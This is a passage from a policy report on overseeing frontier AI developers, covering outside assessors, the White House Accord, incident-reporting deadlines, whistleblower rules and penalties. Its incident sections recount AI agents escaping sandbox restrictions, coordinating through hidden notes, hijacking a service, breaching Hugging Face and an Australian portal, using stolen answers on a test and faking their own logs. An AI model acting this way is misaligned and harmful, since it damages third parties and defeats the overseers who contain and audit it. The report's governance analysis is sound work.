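| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings as it goes along, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

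Apollo has the clearest task, which is to examine four claims that OpenAI would like to make: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Outsiders could not otherwise check the claim about internal use.

The assessors still have much less access than an employee. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo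 must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Apollo's publication terms show how such limits work. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning from the monitoring system. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may redact evidence for confidentiality, but not merely because it is unfavourable. A careful reader would know that information was missing, but not what it was.

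thezvi makes a more basic criticism: none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They study models and tests, while earlier sections suggest that the pressure acts on launch dates, staff and computing power. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would include how test results affect decisions to release a model, which would go some way towards filling the gap.

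The agreements would also do little to reassure rivals. Fudenberg and Koh argued for letting evaluators in because firms could then prove they had not secretly sped up. But Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models, and none of the four evaluators is measuring OpenAI's pace. The agreements still give more access than American federal law requires of any developer, including access to models and records that outsiders had rarely seen.

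### The White House Accord

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented its agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026.

The firms promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into computer systems. They also promised outside assessment and a committee of independent board members to review reports on the firm's controls. The government announced no way of enforcing any of this. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called the agreement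 "morally binding". A firm that breaks it would pay no fine but might be embarrassed, which is probably not enough to slow the race.

On 3 December officials met the signatories, with SpaceX, which had bought xAI, in its place, and agreed some dates. CNA (2026) gives them as follows:

- By 31 December 2026, each firm is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce internal controls.
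- By 31 January 2027, each firm is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask a firm on 1 January who its auditor is. But each firm hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor will begin without settled criteria. The firms also appear to be writing the standards themselves, which would let one firm pass an audit that another would fail. The Accord is unclear about how much an auditor must see, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the signatories' option as an "independent external auditor or evaluator". A firm could plausibly satisfy that with a six-week pilot.

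To find out whether the Accord has changed anything, an official should ask for each auditor's contract in February. The scope and length of the audit and the auditor's right to publish would be more informative than the auditor's name.

### Audits required by state law

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028. If an auditor's job is to compare a developer's conduct with its own safety framework, a firm with a vague framework can easily pass. The auditor can still establish useful facts, such as whether the firm ran the tests it described and whether the person named as responsible for a release had seen the results.

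California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer must state in its transparency report how far outside evaluators took part, but it can comply by truthfully reporting that none did. The state has gone further for particular products. On 10 September 2026 its governor approved SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on children's safety and companion chatbots. Goyal and colleagues cite it as an example of the growing number of laws that require audits or related assessments. A company might therefore need outside scrutiny of a companion chatbot used by teenagers but not of the frontier model it runs on.

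Since July 2023, New York City employers have needed an independent bias audit before using certain automated tools to choose staff, and must publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for these summaries at 391 employers and found 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. To avoid the same problem, an audit requirement for frontier developers needs a regulator that keeps a list of covered firms and checks that each has filed a report.

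### How outside checks fail, and the signs

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They add that AI assessment organisations are small, and that some assessors may still hold shares in a developer they used to work for, while others may hope for a job at one. An official can ask what share of an assessor's income comes from one developer, what shares its staff hold, and what other contracts it has with that developer.

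Refusing payment from a firm only partly protects an assessor's independence. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the workspace. But Transluce needs OpenAI's permission for next year's larger assessment, and needing permission can influence an assessor as a fee does. If an assessor publishes a critical report and the firm does not invite it back, an official should find out why.

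Firms could pay for outside assessments without choosing the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie point to the German boiler owners who, after a fatal explosion in 1865, founded a shared inspection association that grew into TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. For AI, a regulator could collect a levy from firms and assign the assessors itself. OpenAI's planned spending on compute and infrastructure averages about $171bn a year, so a levy of 0.01% of that would raise about $17m annually. This would pay for many assessors, if enough qualified people were available.

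Embedded evaluators also have a social reason to be gentle. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors with a badge and a desk start going for drinks with the staff and find it hard to criticise friends. But he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Moving evaluators between firms every few months would make these friendships less likely while keeping that access, though each new team would need time to learn how the firm works.

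A firm can get a more favourable report by limiting what assessors examine. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases the company also approves the assessors' staff and chooses whom they may interview. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) Some screening is reasonable, since a spy could apply for the job. The best evidence that a firm has narrowed an assessment is a list of what the assessor requested and what the firm refused, which Transluce has promised to publish. A regulator that required this list from every assessor could see which subjects a firm refuses to open to them year after year.

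Employees may also become afraid to help outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, the remaining staff have reason to be cautious, so if no employee approaches an assessor unprompted, the assessor should not assume that nothing is wrong.

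Findings can also stay private. In October Reuters reported that behind the industry's call for independent reviews was a dispute over what gets made public. Earlier arrangements restricted what testers could publish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that its own safety reports covered outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves room for omissions. METR warned readers not to treat its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 as robust formal oversight.

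Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of a jailbreak would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish, which is normal practice in computer security. The delay should have a fixed limit, such as 90 days. Under the current agreements, Transluce's unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sending the same version to a regulator would let someone outside the company judge whether the redactions were fair. A regulator should be suspicious when an assessment has ended and no report appears, or when all the redactions concern the same subject.

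Even an honest, well-funded assessor may use outdated methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. Such tests reveal little about an agent that works for hours with software tools. Newer tests can fall behind too. METR could give no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended so heavily on choices in the analysis. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

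Outside checks improve slowly partly because auditors struggle to hire experts. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, and developers can pay those experts far more than a non-profit can. An official can recognise an outdated test when nearly every model gets the top score, when the assessor has not changed the test since the firm's products became able to act on their own, or when two reasonable ways of analysing the same runs give very different results. In those cases a pass is weak evidence about the model, and the regulator should ask for a new test before relying on the result.

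## Learning of failures as they happen

Between outside assessments, a regulator usually depends on the developer to report its own failures. California and the EU already require such reports, and New York will from January 2027. These rules need to define a reportable incident and set a deadline for reporting it. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 exposed weaknesses in both the definitions and the deadlines.

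### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
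- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft, even though the thief could remove the model's safeguards.

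Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition. They tested it on the Hugging Face attack in July, when little about it was public. The attack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, and OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke that. But it was hard to argue that the attack showed materially increased catastrophic risk, so OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

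California's officials agreed. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research published their account of the attack, in which agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That is much better evidence of deception than the public had in July. It doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk, but it shows that the definition is flawed, because officials may need the results of an investigation to decide whether a firm had to file a report, and that report is what would have prompted the investigation.

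The agency's spokesperson defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that it was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is a weak argument, because reports take little work. A Californian report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

The EU's definition is wider. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough. Kwon and Casper note that the reporting duty applies throughout a model's life, so a developer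 can't avoid it by keeping the model internal. The attack on Hugging Face would very probably qualify as a serious incident.

### When the clock starts

The deadlines differ in length and also in what starts them.

| Regime | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably |
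| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

California and New York also require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's trigger leaves room for delay because the definition of a *critical safety incident* contains legal judgements. A firm can know everything its agents did as soon as they did it, and still claim that it discovered the incident only three weeks later, when its lawyers finished their analysis. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) addresses this by also starting the reporting period when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief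 that an incident has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the final law kept this wording.

Reports filed on short deadlines contain little detail, since a firm may know very little after three days. The EU Code therefore requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In California and New York, a developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

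### The attack on Hugging Face

The dates before 16 July come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

- **May.** Agents in training runs, blocked from the internet, looked for ways round the restriction. They started leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour around that time.
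- **26–27 June.** Agents in a cybersecurity test took administrator's control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test but decided that they did not need to stop it.
- **4–7 July.** The agents' activity crashed the service. Staff discovered the takeover on 5 July, took the service offline and tightened the restrictions, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another.
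- **8–13 July.** Agents found another way out on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had already told law enforcement, without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
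- **19–21 July.** OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. The next day it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and only then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI went public on 21 July.
- **26 August.** OpenAI published its report of 37 pages, and METR and Redwood published theirs, of 91.

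The table below shows when a report would have been due, counting from three possible starting dates, if each regime had been in force and had covered the event. The EU column uses the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

| Clock starts on | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when staff traced the alert to the test | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
| 5 July, when staff found the takeover | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
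| 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

The reporting period for the attack itself can only start on 20 July. OpenAI published an account the next day, before every deadline in the bottom row, though a public statement is not a filing with a regulator. In California, a firm that used all the time allowed could have reported 24 days after the attack began. In New York, it would have had to report within 12 days. OpenAI spent the first nine days finding out what had happened.

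The top two rows concern the earlier takeover, which harmed nobody outside OpenAI. California's law would not have covered it. If New York's deadline had applied, a report would have been due at least three days before the agents reached Hugging Face. Officials could hardly have read, understood and acted on it in three days. The report would more likely have helped inside the firm. Somebody senior would have had to sign an account of what the agents had done, and the responsible leaders might have learned about the agents' notes before the tests resumed.

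### The Australian Medicare portal

In the second incident, OpenAI's agents accessed the Australian government's portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

Whether OpenAI reported within California's 15-day limit depends on when in August it learned of the incident. If it learned on 26 August or later, it reported in time. If it learned at the start of the month, it took 40 days to report and missed the limit by more than three weeks. In either case, it would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline by at least a week and the EU's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches by at least five days.

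None of these deadlines clearly bound OpenAI. California's would apply only if the access had led to injury or catastrophic harm, or had involved the kind of deception in the fourth category. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU Code's definition might cover the intrusion, but reports under the Code go to European authorities. California's agency may pass a developer's report to the legislature, the governor, the US government or other state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. A firm could therefore have complied with every rule in the table without the Australians being told.

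### Slow detection

The Medicare case also shows how little a shorter reporting deadline can achieve. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the agents' access. Replacing a 15-day limit with a 72-hour one would have saved at most 12 days, and a report filed exactly on the shorter deadline would still have arrived 47 to 77 days after the agents got in.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also gives firms a reason to monitor less carefully. Suppose two developers each have an agent that breaks into another company on 1 March. One developer monitors its tests closely, finds out on 2 March and must report by 17 March under California law. The other barely monitors its tests and finds out in June, when the victim complains. It then has 15 days to report, so it can still meet the deadline. If the victim never traces the attack, the second developer never finds out and never reports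 it.

OpenAI's monitoring was weakest where its agents had the fewest safeguards. The company had switched off some protections so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. In its report, OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe, but it also acknowledges that some warning signs could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several, including the alert of 27 June. OpenAI therefore had relevant information in several parts of the company before it understood what was happening.

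New York's "reasonable belief" test helps in this kind of case, where staff have the facts but nobody draws the conclusion. It doesn't help when nobody has the facts, so a regulator would also need rules on how firms monitor their models. Those rules could require incident reports to give the date of the earliest sign in the firm's records as well as the date of discovery, so that officials could see the gap and ask about it. An outside assessor could also stage a harmless breakout and time how long the firm takes to notice, since a firm that needs three weeks to notice a staged breakout will probably not notice a real one within three days.

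Victims may also detect an attack before the firm responsible does. Hugging Face, for example, detected the attack before OpenAI did. Anyone can report to California's agency through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the law requires the agency to review only the reports that come from developers, and merely permits it to review those from the public. The agency should review reports from companies that AI agents have attacked as carefully as it reviews developers' reports.

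### Near misses

A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. The events of May and June at OpenAI were near misses, and they contained most of the information needed to expect what happened in July. Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting depend on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. Their examples are unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures.

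Near misses also reveal causes that other firms may share. Axios reported that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers by unintended methods, which can reinforce the habit. Other developers train agents in similar ways. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own soon after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If OpenAI had told other developers in May what its agents were doing, those developers could have checked their own training runs.

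One argument against requiring firms to report everything they record is that they may record less. Aviation offers a partial answer. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme to which American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls. People report partly because NASA cannot punish them. NASA also removes the names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish an accidental violation if the person responsible reported it within ten days.

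A similar rule for AI could protect a developer from penalties for a near miss that it reports promptly, and penalise a developer that records a near miss but does not report it. The rule would work less well than in aviation, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so readers will often be able to guess which developer an anonymous report describes. A firm's staff may also get used to near misses and stop regarding them as worth reporting, as NASA's own shuttle engineers did with damaged seals.

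### Sorting reports and publishing them

A wide definition would bring in many more reports, so an agency needs a way to triage them. Ziosi and her co-authors count this among the choices California still has to make.

Suppose that five developers each report 40 near misses a month, and that reading each report properly takes three hours. Reading all 200 would take 600 hours, the work of about four full-time officials. If officials instead spent ten minutes on each report and then ten hours on each of the 20 most worrying, the total would be about 233 hours. Two people could manage that, but they could overlook serious problems if they chose the wrong 20 reports.

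Officials could decide which incidents to read about in full by checking whether a model got past a control meant to contain it, whether it affected anyone outside the firm, and whether the same thing had happened before. By these criteria, the events of 26 May deserved a full reading. Agents had reached the internet against the rules, and some had used leaked credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but an official who had read about it would have known that Hugging Face was the company to warn.

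California keeps incident reports out of its public records. From 1 January 2027 its emergency agency must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of incidents each year, and New York's new office must do the same from 2028. The usual reasons for confidential filing also apply to incident reports, but anonymity is hard with so few firms. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers under California's law were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

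Publication also lets outside experts help, including people an agency could not hire. Arnold and Llerena observe that outside experts, including employees of competing companies, quickly identified the important gaps in OpenAI's first account. They would ask how hard the escape was, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took and whether anything similar had happened before. A law could require only a short notice at first and the answers to those questions later, so that reporting does not distract staff who are still containing an incident.

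The best arrangement is probably a confidential notice within days, a warning to the victim as soon as the firm can identify it, and a public account once the danger has passed. California's reporting rule doesn't require the warning to the victim, though data breach laws may sometimes do so.

### An independent investigator

A firm's report contains what the firm believes happened, so someone else should check it after a serious failure. METR and Redwood checked OpenAI's account of the July attack, but OpenAI asked them to and set the limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they examined as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive the security failures were, or how well the company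 had investigated and fixed them.

Their report therefore describes the agents in detail but includes almost nothing about the company. It leaves out who decided on 27 June to let the test continue, what that person knew, and whether a launch schedule affected the decision. A regulator concerned with pressure inside the firm would most want that information.

Prosecutors can demand information about failures. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and California's has sued the company, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. But a prosecutor has to win a case, and a company facing one will have its lawyers approve every answer.

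In the United States, aviation separates accident investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and is independent of the aviation regulator. It can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings and recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or make rules. Courts cannot admit its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. The manufacturer and the airline send experts to help establish the facts, but these experts take no part in the analysis. Using company experts this way would suit AI, because most of the people who understand a model work for its developer.

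An AI board would face problems that air investigators do not. Investigators can keep a wrecked aircraft in a hangar, but a developer can retrain or delete a model within days, so the law would have to require firms to preserve the model, its logs and its instructions as soon as an incident happened. A board would also compete with developers for expert staff. Air investigations often take a year or more, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period. METR and Redwood published five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. A board could publish a preliminary report on the facts just as quickly and take longer to investigate the causes.

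An investigation board could not investigate every incident. California's attorney general counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. The board might be required to open an inquiry whenever a model escaped its containment and entered someone else's systems, and could choose which other incidents to investigate. That choice should not depend on the firm's consent.

### What staff can report

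Employees often know about a failure before the firm has admitted it, as OpenAI's internal team did in May. California's law protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the firm. A developer may not punish them for doing so or forbid it by contract.

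If such an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the firm must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter, they must show the reports to their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

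These protections are strong, but they might not cover an engineer who maintained the software service that OpenAI's agents took over. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation. Even a covered employee who feared in June that agents would break into another company would have had difficulty claiming protection, because the danger has to come from a catastrophic risk and a break-in at one company probably wouldn't qualify. Reporting that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework would have been safer, if the framework was precise enough for anyone to identify a violation.

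The list of protected recipients leaves out journalists and outside assessors. OpenAI's disputed dismissals in the autumn gave staff a reason to be wary of talking to assessors. Adding accredited assessors to the list would be a small change, and they would then learn more from their time inside a firm.

New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower rules, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool that lets people report breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered such reports since August 2026, and it protects contractors as well as employees. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but would probably have to rely on American law if their employer retaliated.

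There is very little public evidence about whether staff use any of these channels. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of employees' reports to the state, but firms do not have to publish how many people used their internal channels. Most public disclosures have come from people who resigned or lost their jobs and then spoke to journalists. This is weak evidence that the official channels fail, because someone whose complaint succeeds has little reason to go to a journalist.

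An official could ask each large developer how many internal reports it received in a year, how long each took to resolve, and how many changed a decision. A firm with thousands of employees and several breakouts but no reports would need to explain why there were none.

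## Changing what firms gain from speed

Registration, disclosure, audits and incident reports help a regulator see what a firm is doing. They change what the firm gains from speed only indirectly, if customers leave over a bad report or a rival feels less pressure to rush because it can see that nobody has secretly sped up. A firm that expects neither can obey every rule described so far and still profit from releasing a model a month early. A regulator can make rushing more expensive, mostly through penalties. It can also reduce the profit from rushing, which is harder because much of that profit comes from getting ahead of competitors.

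### The European Commission's powers

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as the law firm explains in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model that they suspect poses a systemic risk. It has four main powers, in rising order of severity:

1. It can demand documents and information from the provider.
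2. If these do not settle the matter, it can evaluate the model.
3. It can require the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can impose a fine.

Before the third step, the AI Office may hold talks with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover "in the preceding financial year" or €15m, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds for a fine, which include refusing access to a model, giving misleading information and ignoring a required measure. The Commission can therefore fine a firm for hiding a problem without first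 proving that the problem was dangerous.

### State penalties and California's suit against OpenAI

American state laws on frontier developers allow much smaller penalties. In California, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1m per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. New York's cap is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

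California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older and more general laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. One claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but that it removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and ran them in an environment they could escape from.

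The state blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and ...". To prove that, it would need the company's internal records. If the case gets far enough that each side must hand over documents, it may reveal more about OpenAI's decisions than the independent report on the attack did.

Much of the press coverage concerned Bonta's count of 80 known incidents, which CBS News reported. The count is based on OpenAI's own statement to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Their seriousness is hard to judge because, according to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few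 dozen messages.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also listed steps it had taken since July, including publishing technical reports and strengthening its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first point has some merit. If several developers run similar risks and only one is penalized, the others gain an advantage over it and the race continues. But that point does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

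The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. There are two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, so 80 violations would cost them $400,000. The total could reach hundreds of millions of dollars if the court counted each misleading message to a customer as a violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302m against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 communications.

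No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported the suit, and a contested case like this can take years. Other states have sued too, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the suits that eight attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state courts. Florida's suit, filed in June, deals most directly with speed. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and Sam Altman of putting speed to market before users' safety. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation as well as damages, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) notes that it has sued Altman personally. Executives have little to fear from shareholders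 if they can say the whole industry made the same mistake, but that excuse may help a defendant less in court.

### What the penalties cost a large firm

A firm with revenue of $70bn a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, takes in about $192m a day, or $133,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Amount | Equivalent in the firm's income |
|---|---|---|
| EU maximum, 3% of turnover | $2.1bn | About 11 days |
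| New York, later violation | $3m | About 23 minutes |
| California's AI law, one violation | $1m | Under 8 minutes |
| California's unfair competition claim, one violation by two defendants | $5,000 | About 2 seconds |

Even 80 maximum penalties under California's AI law would cost this firm only about ten hours' income.

A penalty deters a firm if its amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the firm gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a firm could release a model a month early by skipping required tests, which would raise that month's revenue by 5%, or $292m. The EU's maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 14%. If the firm expected a fine of a quarter of the maximum, the chance would have to be above 56%. A penalty of $1m per violation, even if certain, would deter it only if officials could prove more than 292 violations.

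The gain in this example is a guess. The firm's profit from the early month would be smaller than the revenue, but customers who chose its model in that month might stay for years. Either way, the state penalties are hundreds of times too small to matter as a cost. They may still matter because they publicly establish that a firm broke the law, which could frighten customers, insurers or a board.

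The EU's fine also lags behind a growing firm's revenue. OpenAI's reported forecasts are $36bn in revenue for 2026 and $105bn for 2027. On those figures, a fine decided in 2027 and based on 2026 could reach $1.1bn, less than four days of the firm's 2027 revenue. "Preceding" most likely means the year before the Commission's decision, since EU courts usually read similar words in competition law that way. If so, a long investigation would raise the maximum fine for a growing firm, because a decision in 2029 would use 2028 revenue even for an offence committed in 2026. However, the firm would have had the use of the money in the meantime.

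Taking back the firm's profits avoids the problem of a cap, but it doesn't deter a firm that expects to escape detection. If officials catch three violations in ten and confiscate the gains from each, a firm can still expect to keep 70% of its gains. The penalty would have to be more than three times the gain to remove the incentive.

An order to withdraw a model fits the offence better than a fine, because it takes away time on the market. If a fifth of the firm's revenue came from the EU, losing all its sales there would cost $38m a day, so 55 days would cost as much as the maximum fine. Withdrawing one model would cost less, but a firm that launched a month early and then lost a month of sales would have gained little from hurrying. The main drawback is that withdrawal also harms customers who have built software on the model, so officials will hesitate to use this power except in serious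 cases. A power to delay a launch would harm customers less, since nobody would yet depend on the model.

### Gan's model of racing and common rules

All these penalties depend on catching a firm that has broken a rule, but a firm can race without breaking any. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule on speed.

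Gan models a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm divides its computing power among research, safety work and customers. A capable AI model is dangerous for as long as it exists, and training a stronger one adds danger because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and in Gan's model a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds.

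Delay therefore has a benefit and a cost. The firm knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it spends longer there. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month the value of a month. Technically, it is the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks. A firm slows down only if the value of a month exceeds a hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

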